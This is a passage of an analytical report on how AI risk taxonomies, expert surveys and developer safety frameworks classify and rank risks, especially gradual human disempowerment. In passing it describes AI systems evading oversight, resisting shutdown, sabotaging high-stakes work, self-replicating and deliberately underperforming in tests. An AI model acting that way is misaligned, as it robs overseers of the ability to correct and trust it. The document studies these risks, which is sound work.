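The coders kept the risk as a single entry but put it under "loss of human agency and autonomy", a category that describes something milder. In Chin's scenario, widespread AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. Chin classes the risk as unintentional, leaves open which entity causes it, and emphasises that it comes from many AI systems rather than one. The description also includes parts of Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, so the entry combines two theories with different outcomes. A policymaker who saw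 only the category label would probably not guess that the scenario could lead to starvation.

### How often risk lists mention each part

General lists of AI risks include two parts of gradual disempowerment about as often as they include fraud. Loss of human agency appears in 34% of the documents, power centralization in 41%, and fraud in 37%. The most common subdomains are unfair discrimination (63%), cyberattacks and weapons (60%), and privacy breaches and unreliable AI systems (56% each). Multi-agent risks are rare, at 7%.

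These percentages can't be added together because one document can mention several subdomains. Each coded risk goes into only one subdomain, so shares of risks can be added. The five subdomains in the table hold about 13% of the risks in the repository, compared with 5% for fraud. That 13% overstates how much of the repository is about people losing influence over institutions, because many entries in those five subdomains cover other risks, such as artists losing income to image generators.

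Few documents cover much of the range. The median document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and even the broadest, which covers 20, does not cover the devaluation of human effort.

Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications, so they excluded documents devoted to a single category of risk. The paper that introduced gradual disempowerment isn't among the 74. The percentages therefore measure how often general lists mention a topic, which may differ a lot from how much researchers write about it.

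Inconsistent names make counting harder still. Slattery and colleagues borrow two terms from psychology, the "jingle" fallacy of using one name for different things and the "jangle" fallacy of using different names for one thing. Slow loss of influence is a clear case of the jangle fallacy. It may appear as gradual disempowerment, gradual loss of control, passive loss of control or loss of human agency, and a search for one of these terms would miss the others.

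But rarity alone can't explain why gradual disempowerment has no subdomain. AI welfare, the question of how people should treat AI systems that might have feelings, appears in 3% of documents and has its own subdomain. A more likely explanation is that gradual disempowerment fit reasonably well into several existing categories, while welfare fit into none.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative also uses the repository's family of categories in its expert survey on which risks will cause the most severe harm, and to classify reported incidents in its tracker. A risk without a category therefore can't get its own score or incident count.

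### By route to harm

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe criticised the habit of dividing AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in a way its designers didn't intend, and misuse. They thought this division draws attention to the last step before the harm and to whoever or whatever took it. They added a third category, structural risk, in which AI changes the conditions under which people and organisations act, so that harm can follow even if nothing malfunctions and nobody intends it.

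Nuclear deterrence is one of their examples. If better AI sensors let one country find another's hidden missiles, the second country may doubt that it could still retaliate after an attack, and may feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. The sensors work as designed, and the country that bought them may have wanted only to defend itself.

This scheme classifies the cloned voice as misuse and gradual disempowerment as structural, keeping the latter in a single category. The bank's system works and the bank breaks no law, but competition causes much of the harm. Of the schemes here, this one best describes how that harm comes about.

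The disadvantage is that the category is too broad to offer much practical guidance. Nuclear instability, arms races and mass unemployment can all be structural risks too, and they have little in common as practical problems. A finance ministry told that gradual disempowerment is a structural risk still wouldn't know what to measure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also meant structure as a perspective on AI risk in general, and it applies to the fraud. If banks had made transfers instant because their rivals did, the clerk's employer would have had less time to stop the payment.

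*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly divides risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Misalignment means AI systems pursue goals that conflict with what people wanted. Systemic risks, in the ordinary rather than the EU's legal sense, don't require any single AI system to behave badly. On this account, most real risks combine the categories. For example, competition can push a company to release a system before testing it properly, which makes misalignment more likely. Pure examples of any category are therefore probably unusual, and someone still has to decide which part of a mixed case determines its category.

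### By policy heading

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to produce and to which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, has three headings and eight risks:

- **Malicious use:** AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks.
- **Malfunctions:** reliability challenges; loss of control.
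- **Systemic risks:** labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy.

The headings roughly match different parts of a government. Police and security services deal with malicious use, safety engineers and product regulators with malfunctions, and labour or social ministries with much of the rest. The cloned voice falls under criminal activity.

Gradual disempowerment could fit under three of the eight headings. Loss of control is the most obvious, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that Kulveit and colleagues don't use that label for their scenario, although what they describe is close to it. But the heading mainly suits a different scenario. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, loss of control might occur if AI systems learn to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut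 them down. The bank's lending system does none of this. The bank could switch it off at any time, but would then have nobody who knew how to approve a loan. "Passive loss of control", the term Bengio and colleagues use for over-reliance on AI, describes the bank much better, but it fits awkwardly under malfunctions because the lending system hasn't malfunctioned.

The heading "labour market impacts" covers jobs and wages, which are only one source of people's influence. Under "risks to human autonomy", Bengio and colleagues summarise evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking, that people accept AI outputs without enough scrutiny, and that a small share of those who use AI companions become lonelier. These findings about individuals are useful, but they wouldn't show whether a parliament still depended on its voters. The choice of heading therefore affects which evidence people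 collect. An economist working on the labour chapter will look for unemployment and a psychologist working on autonomy will run experiments on users, but neither has a particular reason to study whether states still need their citizens.

The publication also has no heading for concentration of power. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists it among the challenges the publication reviews, alongside labour markets and human autonomy, which each have their own section.

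Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped topics such as bias, privacy and copyright that the 2025 edition had covered. Several of the remaining risks are speculative, so the narrower scope doesn't favour the near term. But it may suit gradual disempowerment poorly, because many early steps towards disempowerment need only ordinary AI, widely adopted by organisations.

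### A list for organisations

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its generative AI profile in 2024. It helps organisations that build or use generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content, to identify risks and choose actions to manage them. The profile has 12 categories:

1. Information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
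2. Confabulation, in which a system confidently presents false content
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. Data privacy
5. Environmental impacts
6. Harmful bias or homogenization
7. Human-AI configuration
8. Information integrity
9. Information security
10. Intellectual property
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content
12. Value chain and component integration, which concerns parts and data from other suppliers

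Telephone fraud with a cloned voice fits less neatly into NIST's classification than into the others. It could go under information security, where NIST mentions phishing, or under information integrity, where NIST mentions deepfakes.

The category nearest to gradual disempowerment is human-AI configuration, which covers problems such as over-reliance, automation bias and emotional attachment to AI. A bank could usefully apply it to find out whether its loan officers approve recommendations without reading them, but it would be checking for bad lending decisions. If the system lent more accurately than the officers did, the bank would have little reason to worry about their declining role. When Slattery and colleagues coded the profile, they found risks in 10 of their 24 subdomains. Those 10 included only one of the five subdomains in the table above, the devaluation of human effort.

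The omission is partly deliberate, since NIST limited the profile to risks that already had some empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The profile is also meant for organisations, which can change their own procedures but can do little individually about a loss of influence across a whole society. A bank that kept its loan officers for society's sake, for example, might lose business to one that didn't. A list made for organisations can reasonably leave this risk to governments, provided that governments include it in their own lists.

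### Whether to split the risk

The main argument for splitting gradual disempowerment into parts is that they need different remedies. A law could give rejected borrowers the right to a decision by a person. A competition authority could block a merger between two AI suppliers. A treasury could tax profits from automation, and engineers could test how trading agents interact. No single office could do all of this, and an official responsible for "loss of human influence" in general might not do any of it. Chin expects much of the work to lie in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met, rather than in the technology itself. Those tasks already belong to several ministries.

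Splitting loss of influence across categories also lets people act before the dispute over it is settled. A regulator can act on a few companies' control of an important technology without accepting all six claims in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Creating a category for the complete theory would require more confidence in its final claim than the evidence supports.

Much of the danger of losing human influence comes from how separate risks combine, and no category in the MIT scheme covers the combination. Suppose one team assesses the risk to jobs and another assesses the risk to political power. The first decides that mass unemployment would be tolerable because voters would demand generous benefits. The second decides that a weaker parliament would be tolerable because workers could still strike. Each team relies on a protection that the other expects to fail, so both report a moderate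 risk. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their repository doesn't capture interactions between risks.

Separate remedies can also work against one another. If a competition authority broke a dominant AI supplier into five companies, power would be less concentrated, but the five might compete harder to sell automation, and banks might then replace their loan officers sooner.

Splitting a risk across subdomains can distort a ranking even when everyone answers honestly. Suppose 100 officials each name the subdomain that worries them most. Forty are worried about gradual disempowerment, and their votes divide evenly among the five subdomains it is split across, so each subdomain gets 8. Fifteen choose fraud. Fraud then ranks above all five, although far more officials were worried about disempowerment.

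A taxonomist could also split the fraud across several categories. The criminal needed a recording of the director's voice, a capable voice model, a trusting clerk and a bank that moved the money quickly, which might go under privacy, dangerous capabilities, over-reliance and poor regulation respectively. The fraud is kept in one category partly because it is an old crime with a name, identifiable victims and institutions such as the police to deal with it, rather than because the harm is simple. Gradual disempowerment got its name in 2025 and has no identifiable victims or institutions that investigate it.

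The case for splitting the loss of human influence across several headings is strong for assigning work but much weaker for ranking risks. A taxonomy could do both by listing the separate mechanisms under a single heading. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes a division by the philosopher Adam Bales that could serve as a model, although Bales was writing about AI takeover. He distinguishes domination, in which AI systems exercise power over people, from incapacitation, in which they undermine people's ability to get what they want, and disenfranchisement, in which AI rather than people plays the key role in determining humanity's future.

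The heading would also need a test that applies to the whole risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests asking whether people can preserve or restore meaningful agency as they delegate more to AI and come to depend on it. It applies this test to AI systems, people, institutions, infrastructure and incentives together, rather than to a model alone, and it doesn't treat a temporary loss of control as proof of a permanent one. For the bank, this would mean finding out whether it could still make loans without the system, whether a rejected customer could get the decision changed, and how long it would take to train new loan officers.

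A simpler change would be to let coders give a risk several codes instead of only the most relevant one. The category shares would then add up to more than 100%, making charts untidy, but a search for power centralization would also find the entries on gradual disempowerment.

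## How scoring turns a list into a ranking

Assessors usually rank risks by expected harm, which is severity weighted by likelihood. The ranking depends heavily on how many years of harm they count and on what the severity scale treats as damage. Either choice can move a slow harm from the bottom to the top.

### The expected-harm rule

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk broadly in its information security vocabulary as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". It mentions the combination of consequences and likelihood only in a note to the definition, which O'Reilly's *Risk Management* quotes. NIST includes that combination in its main definition of risk for AI, which it adapted from ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management.

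Strictly, neither definition requires anyone to multiply. NIST describes risk only as a function of the two quantities, and a company that sorts its risks into a red, amber and green grid is using a function too. But Saeri and colleagues read ISO 31000 as advising organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood, and to divide their efforts in proportion to expected harm. For a harm that could happen in any of several years, this means adding the years up:

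expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that the harm happens in year 1, s₁ is the damage it would do, and so on up to year n, the time horizon. Neither definition includes a horizon. According to a NIST comparison, ISO's standard on AI risk has separate clauses on defining risk criteria, assessing consequences and assessing likelihood. An assessor would presumably choose n while defining the criteria.

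### Fraud now, collapse later

Suppose AI-aided fraud costs a country $4 billion a year from now on. Its banks are also handing more and more of their lending to AI, and from year 6 there is a 1% chance each year of a financial collapse. The collapse would cost $1 trillion and could happen only once.

| Years counted | Expected loss from fraud | Expected loss from collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20 billion | $0 |
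| 8 | $32 billion | $30 billion |
| 9 | $36 billion | $39 billion |
| 30 | $120 billion | $222 billion |

When the risks are scored over five years, the fraud is the only one worth mentioning. The collapse moves ahead of it at nine years and is nearly twice as bad over 30, though nothing about either risk has changed.

The 30-year figure for the collapse is $222 billion rather than $250 billion because the collapse can happen only once. The chance of getting through 25 years without it is 0.99 to the 25th power, or about 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of losing $1 trillion.

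The longer horizon includes a risk that the short one leaves out, but the evidence for that risk is much weaker. A country can count its fraud losses, whereas an estimate of the chance of an unprecedented collapse could easily be wrong by a factor of two, or ten. If the yearly chance of collapse is really half of 1%, the expected loss over 30 years drops to about $118 billion and the fraud narrowly ranks first again.

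### What discounting does to the order

Economists usually give later losses less weight, partly because money can earn a return in the meantime. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a $100 loss in 30 years counts as about $41 today, and at 7% it counts as about $13. (Whether people's welfare should count for less because they live later is a separate, moral dispute.)

The table below applies these rates to the same two risks. It also adds a slower version of the collapse, which can't happen until year 31 and has a 100-year horizon. All figures are in billions of dollars.

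| Discount rate | Fraud, 30 years | Collapse from year 6, 30 years | Fraud, 100 years | Collapse from year 31, 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 222 | 400 | 505 |
| 3% | 78 | 136 | 126 | 97 |
| 7% | 50 | 76 | 57 | 16 |

Discounting narrows the earlier collapse's lead over the fraud, but reversing the order would take a rate of about 19%, which hardly anyone would defend for public policy. The later collapse also ranks first without discounting, but a rate of 2% is enough to put the fraud ahead.

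So discounting matters most for harms decades away, which is roughly when gradual disempowerment would reach its end state, if it happened at all. For earlier harms, the choice of time horizon matters more. A five-year limit reduces the weight of later harms more than any rate in the table, because it excludes everything after year 5 while leaving earlier harms at full weight.

### How the Delphi study worked

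Few researchers have tried to score many AI risks on a single scale. Saeri and colleagues did so in a Delphi study, surveying 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 finished all three.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments carry on as they are, with no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues described the second scenario in a sentence rather than with a specific figure, which might have anchored the answers. They accept that different experts may have imagined different policies.

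MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains the five-year horizon as a compromise, long enough to include emerging risks but short enough that experts wouldn't be speculating about distant futures. The team considered 10 to 15 years but decided that a longer horizon would add uncertainty without clearly making the results more useful. That is reasonable for a survey, but in the worked example a five-year horizon would have given the collapse a score of zero.

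Because experts rated severity only in their own fields, the ranking compares scores from partly different groups of people. Of the 272 experts, 127 claimed expertise in loss of human agency and 125 in AI misalignment, but only 34 in environmental harm. If environmental specialists are more pessimistic than software engineers, environmental harm will rank higher than it would have if everyone had scored every risk. Saeri and colleagues suspect that specialists may be especially worried about their own field, which would inflate all the scores, but not necessarily by the same amount.

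The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, has published the full scale, and three of its columns give a good idea of how it works.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No injuries, or minor ones | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
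| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The other seven columns are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, human rights and privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied. This rule favours broad categories. "Dangerous capabilities", for instance, includes deception, weapons development, persuasion and cyberattacks, so it can reach level 5 in many ways.

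### What the experts answered

The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were these:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance after mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
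| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 7% |

The last figure for false information comes from PPC Land, a digital marketing trade publication, and the rest come from Saeri and colleagues. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

With pragmatic mitigations, five risks still had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The experts put environmental harm, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks at 12% each. They put power centralization at 11%, the same as inequality and unemployment. Every risk on the list stayed at 5% or more. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half. That risk dropped out of the leading group, and inequality and environmental harm entered it.

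Three of the five that remain (environmental harm, inequality and power centralization) are slow changes to society. Saeri and colleagues report that many of the experts blamed self-reinforcing processes, such as rich companies buying more computing power and more political influence. To explain why safeguards on individual models wouldn't help, Saeri and colleagues cite Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that power is widely spread today because economies and states need people. Gradual disempowerment is therefore part of the explanation of the results, although it wasn't a separate item in the survey.

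The two categories closest to losing control or influence ranked below the leading five. AI misalignment had a 9% chance of catastrophe after mitigation, down 8 percentage points from about 17% under business as usual. Loss of human agency was in neither group of five, so its mean severity was no higher than 3.44 and its chance of catastrophe after mitigation was between 5% and 10%.

### How firm the order is

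The top five risks are separated by 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale. An expert who moved 5 of their 100 points from "severe" to "substantial" would lower a risk's score by that much. All five intervals for the chance of catastrophe include 17% to 18%. The experts seem to think that these risks are serious, but the gap between dangerous capabilities in first place and false information in fifth is too small to mean much.

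The scores probably bunch together because the thresholds for the lower levels are so low. Harm counts as "substantial" at a single casualty or $1 million in losses, anywhere in the world, over five years. Most of the risks on the list have surely passed that point. One expert quoted by PPC Land called the question "severely flawed" for this reason. If 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 each lost a year's work to AI, the damage would be over $1 million, even if AI did far more good than harm overall. Levels 1 and 2 are almost useless for comparing global risks, so most of the information has to fit into the top three.

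The method of averaging also affects the ranking. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* calculates a risk's mean severity by multiplying each severity level's number by its probability and adding the results. In its example, a risk that is 20% likely to be negligible, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic scores 2.55. This resembles the expected-harm rule, but the numbers don't rise in proportion to the harm. Each of the middle levels covers losses about 100 times larger than the level below, while its number is only one higher.

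In that example, the 5% chance of catastrophe adds at least $5 billion to the expected loss, while the other four levels together add at most about $1.5 billion. Catastrophe therefore makes up more than three quarters of the expected loss but only a tenth of the score.

Ranking risks by mean severity can place a smaller expected loss above a larger one. Suppose one risk will certainly cause a $50 million loss, and another has an 80% chance of being minor and a 20% chance of costing $100 billion. The first scores 3.0 and the second 2.6, although the second's expected loss is at least 400 times larger. The method therefore favors harms that are nearly certain and moderately bad, and these tend to be the near-term ones.

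Something similar may have happened in the study itself. False information is in the top five by mean severity, but its chance of catastrophe is 12.8%, compared with about 17% for misalignment and, according to PPC Land, 17% for environmental harm. Ranking the risks by chance of catastrophe would move false information down to seventh place or lower.

### One event or five years of losses

Experts may also have disagreed about what counts as a catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a catastrophe as an event with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. But one expert on fraud wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year. The scale has no such threshold, but the figure makes sense as $100 billion spread over five years, which means this expert was adding up losses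 from year to year.

The experts were asked how likely each level of harm was to occur from the risk over the period, which could mean total harm or harm from a single event. Two experts who agreed on every fact about fraud could therefore give it opposite scores. One who added up the losses might put the chance of catastrophe near 100%, while one who had a single disaster in mind might put it near zero, and the average would reflect neither view.

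Adding up losses raises the rank of frequent, well-documented ones, though it is a good way to measure harm and the expected-harm rule requires it. The $4 billion-a-year fraud from the worked example would total $20 billion, which falls into a gap in the scale between "severe", which stops at $10 billion, and "catastrophic", which starts at $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues created this gap when they raised the top threshold after a trial run, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year.

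The top level covers outcomes of very different severity. A million deaths, a $100 billion loss, permanent authoritarian rule and a threat to humanity's existence all score 5. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would make a million deaths about 100 times worse than a $100 billion loss, the smallest that counts as catastrophic. Human extinction would be several orders of magnitude worse still. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths rather than 1 million.

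The scale lets an expert count a permanent change if it begins before 2030, but permanence does not raise the score, so a dictatorship that lasts forever scores the same as a few very bad years of cybercrime.

### Scoring a loss of influence

None of the ten columns measures how much influence people have over their institutions. At the bank whose loan officers have all retired, nobody has died, no building is damaged, no personal data has leaked, and the bank is probably making more money than before. A rejected customer has nobody to argue with, but an expert might call that a limited restriction on rights and score it as negligible. If the same thing happened at every bank, ministry and newspaper, the scores would still be very low until people became poor or lost their rights.

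The democratic norms column comes closest to covering gradual disempowerment, but its examples are stolen elections and authoritarian takeovers. Under gradual disempowerment, elections could be fair but matter less. Some experts presumably read the column broadly enough to include this.

The comments on loss of human agency suggest that people were scoring different things. One expert justified a severity rating by noting that AI uses that erode agency had already caused losses of more than $10,000, an expense a small firm could absorb. Another chose the category as a top concern because society might come to depend on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could switch off, which is something close to the full theory of Kulveit and colleagues.

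Saeri and colleagues had a more extreme version of this problem with AI welfare, because the scale had no column for harm to AI systems. They told experts to adapt the human rights column, which many found difficult. The researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned that its low ratings didn't mean experts thought it unimportant. They gave no such warning specifically about loss of agency, but they did say that the thresholds may be easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change, and that this could bias the scores. So a low score for loss of agency is only weak evidence that the risk is small.

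A short horizon can also give a risk a low rank during the only years when people could prevent it. The expert who worried about the AI agents expected the subject to be neglected, and thought that "all the leverage for avoiding the worst case scenarios" might fall within the next five years. If so, the time to act would run out before most of the harm arrived. Suppose the banks in the worked example could prevent the collapse only by retraining staff during the first five years. A five-year ranking would still put the collapse last throughout those years.

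An assessor could deal with this by distinguishing the date when the harm arrives from the last date when people could prevent it. The study's five-year scores record only the first.

### What worries experts most

When the experts picked their top three concerns for the same five years, they most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer agree on basic facts, tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6%.

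If the experts had spread their three choices evenly, 12.5% of them would have picked each risk. Only about twice that share picked the leading concern, and nearly three quarters left it out of their top three.

The experts' comments help explain why overreliance on AI ranked much higher by concern than by severity. One expert described a gradual erosion of human judgment that "evolves silently" and becomes extremely hard to reverse once institutions have adopted it. Both traits are good reasons to worry about a harm, but neither raises its level on the severity scale before 2030.

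A less flattering explanation is that many of the votes came from non-specialists who had simply read a lot about chatbots.

Experts who feared a general loss of human influence may also have split their votes among power centralization, loss of agency and overreliance. Picking all three would have meant leaving out every other risk.

### Causes and outcomes in one list

Competitive dynamics tied for the highest mean severity, but racing between AI companies doesn't directly hurt anyone. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, described it to MIT Sloan as an "instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a company rushed out a badly tested model and criminals used it to shut down a power grid, an expert could reasonably count the damage under competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, or governance failure.

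According to MIT Sloan, the researchers warn against combining the probabilities into one overall figure. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, there would be an 85% chance of at least one. The figure implied by the experts' beliefs must be lower because the categories overlap and many of the disasters would have common causes, but nobody asked the experts for it.

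Listing causes beside outcomes is reasonable if the purpose is to decide where to intervene, but it makes the order hard to interpret. A regulator who slowed the race between AI companies might reduce several other risks, including the pressure on banks and ministries to automate, but a ranking that treats each row separately wouldn't show those gains.

### Experts and forecasters

The experts' highest estimate was a 21.5% chance of catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues note that many frameworks for managing risk, such as those for dams, would treat even 10% as intolerable. They also report that participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The experts' highest estimate is about 60 times the top of that range and more than 2,000 times the bottom.

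Much of the difference comes from the definition of catastrophe, which was 800 million deaths in the tournaments and 1 million in the Delphi study. If we guess that each tenfold rise in deaths makes a disaster four times rarer, the stricter definition alone would make it about 56 times rarer, which nearly accounts for the gap with the higher forecasts. The factor would have to be about 14, rather than four, to account for the gap with the lowest forecast. The experts could also assign level 5 to an outcome with no deaths, because of financial losses or lock-in.

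Saeri and colleagues think their figures agree with those on forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. In support, they cite a question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. A thousand deaths is a far lower threshold than a million, so agreement with that forecast is little evidence of how likely a much larger disaster is.

Differences in calibration probably explain part of the gap as well. Good forecasters have a record of assigning 10% to things that happen about one time in ten. The Delphi experts have no such record, and research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled generalists do. The format may also have raised the numbers, because people who divide points among several boxes tend towards equal shares, which here would mean 20% for catastrophe.

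Averages can also hide how divided a group is. If four fifths of experts gave a catastrophe a 2% chance and the rest gave it 60%, the average would be 13.6%, an estimate none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes, so averaging probably hid some of that disagreement.

The sample may lean towards worried people, because those who think AI is fairly safe have less reason to spend hours rating its dangers. The researchers could track responses from 826 of the people they invited, and about 20% of those completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves. About 79% of the participants were from Europe or North America, so views from the rest of the world had little weight.

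The forecasters could still be wrong. Saeri and colleagues rely most on a tournament whose results came out in 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI, and specialists know things about AI systems that generalists don't. Participants in that tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Extinction is far worse than 800 million deaths, yet 3% is more than eight times the highest forecast of catastrophe by 2030. These forecasters evidently expected most of the danger to come after the period that the Delphi experts scored.

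Uneven errors in probability estimates affect a ranking more than uniform inflation does. If every expert overestimated every risk tenfold, the ranking would stay the same. But fraud specialists can check their estimates against real losses, while specialists in misalignment or power centralization have no comparable history. Their scores could be too high or too low, and readers can't tell which from the average.

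### Danger and what effort can achieve

The scores also leave out tractability, or how far a given amount of effort would reduce a risk. Saeri and colleagues asked how bad things could get and who should be responsible, but not which remedies would work. The drop between the two scenarios may not measure tractability either. Competitive dynamics fell by about 10 percentage points and environmental harm by about 5, but that doesn't necessarily make competitive dynamics the easier problem. The researchers caution that a large drop could simply mean that a risk had further to fall, or that experts thought work on it was already under way.

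Suppose the country in the worked example has money for one programme. It could halve the fraud, or cut the yearly chance of collapse by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%. Over 30 years without discounting, halving the fraud would save $60 billion and reducing the chance of collapse would save about $20 billion. The fraud programme is the better use of the money, even though the collapse is the bigger risk. But suppose a cheap rule requiring banks to keep some human loan officers would halve the chance of collapse. The expected saving would then be about $104 billion, and the country should fund the rule instead.

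## Which risks company safety policies and laws require firms to track

Developers of the most capable AI models have obligations, some self-imposed and some legal, but these cover far fewer risks than the 24 the Delphi experts rated. Most of the obligations concern weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that escapes control or speeds up its own development. None of the four company policies compared below has a category for gradual disempowerment. Of the three legal texts, only the EU's code of practice could cover it.

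### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities. It names a capability, a way to test for it, a threshold, and the safeguards the developer will apply when a model reaches that threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, describes these elements in some detail.

Google identifies ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it. It calls these thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the threshold for cyberattacks if it could give attackers enough extra help to cause severe harm. Before releasing a new frontier model, staff run "early warning evaluations" to see how close it is to a critical level. One such test might ask a model to break into a copy of a company's network. Staff also set an alert threshold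 slightly below the critical level, because a model could pass the critical level before the next full assessment.

A model that reaches the critical level needs two kinds of safeguard. Security measures stop people from stealing or altering its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Deployment measures, such as monitoring and closing accounts, stop customers from misusing it. Staff then write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body has to agree before the model is generally released.

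If a model reaches none of the thresholds, Google treats its risk as acceptable under the framework. A lending model that could replace every loan officer in a country would pass, provided it was no use to hackers or weapon makers and had none of the other listed capabilities. Google has other policies for other harms, but the framework's safeguards depend on which capabilities it lists. Google chooses them by drawing on its internal risk taxonomies, among other sources, and selecting the areas where it thinks severe harm is most likely.

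### What four developers track

The table compares the frameworks of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, as the latest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, from July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, and Microsoft's framework dates from February 2025.

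| Developer | Misuse risks | Loss-of-control or AI-research risks | Category for gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | AI self-improvement | None |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, at two levels | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | None |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Stealth and situational awareness; acceleration or automation of AI research | None |
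| Microsoft | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks | Advanced autonomy | None |

The lists are similar, but Anthropic's is the only one of the four without a threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI also has a second tier of "research categories" for capabilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet its conditions for tracking. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, these include the abilities to self-replicate, undermine safeguards and deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI is therefore still studying several of the abilities that a runaway AI system would need, and has not set thresholds for them that trigger safeguards.

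OpenAI's conditions for tracking a risk help explain why gradual disempowerment is missing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

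Gradual disempowerment could arguably meet four of the conditions. It would be novel, severe at its worst, and irreversible if lock-in occurred, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a route to it that many people find plausible. But it would be very hard to measure by testing a model. Such a test can show how accurately the model judges loan applications, but not whether a bank still has employees who can judge them.

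Anthropic defines catastrophic risk broadly enough to include gradual disempowerment, as the most severe harms from advanced AI, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". But none of the policy's four thresholds would detect a slow version of this. The threshold for misaligned AI comes closest, because it applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects that it may one day apply to AI used in government. However, the danger has to come from sabotage. If a ministry depended completely on an AI system that did exactly what officials asked, the danger this threshold mainly addresses would not arise.

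Google's category of harmful manipulation covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. This overlaps with the cultural part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but Google is concerned with people misusing a model on a large scale. Google calls the category exploratory, but it still recommends the same security level as for weapons and cyberattacks. It cites the harm's "lower velocity" as a reason against stricter security measures that would seriously slow innovation.

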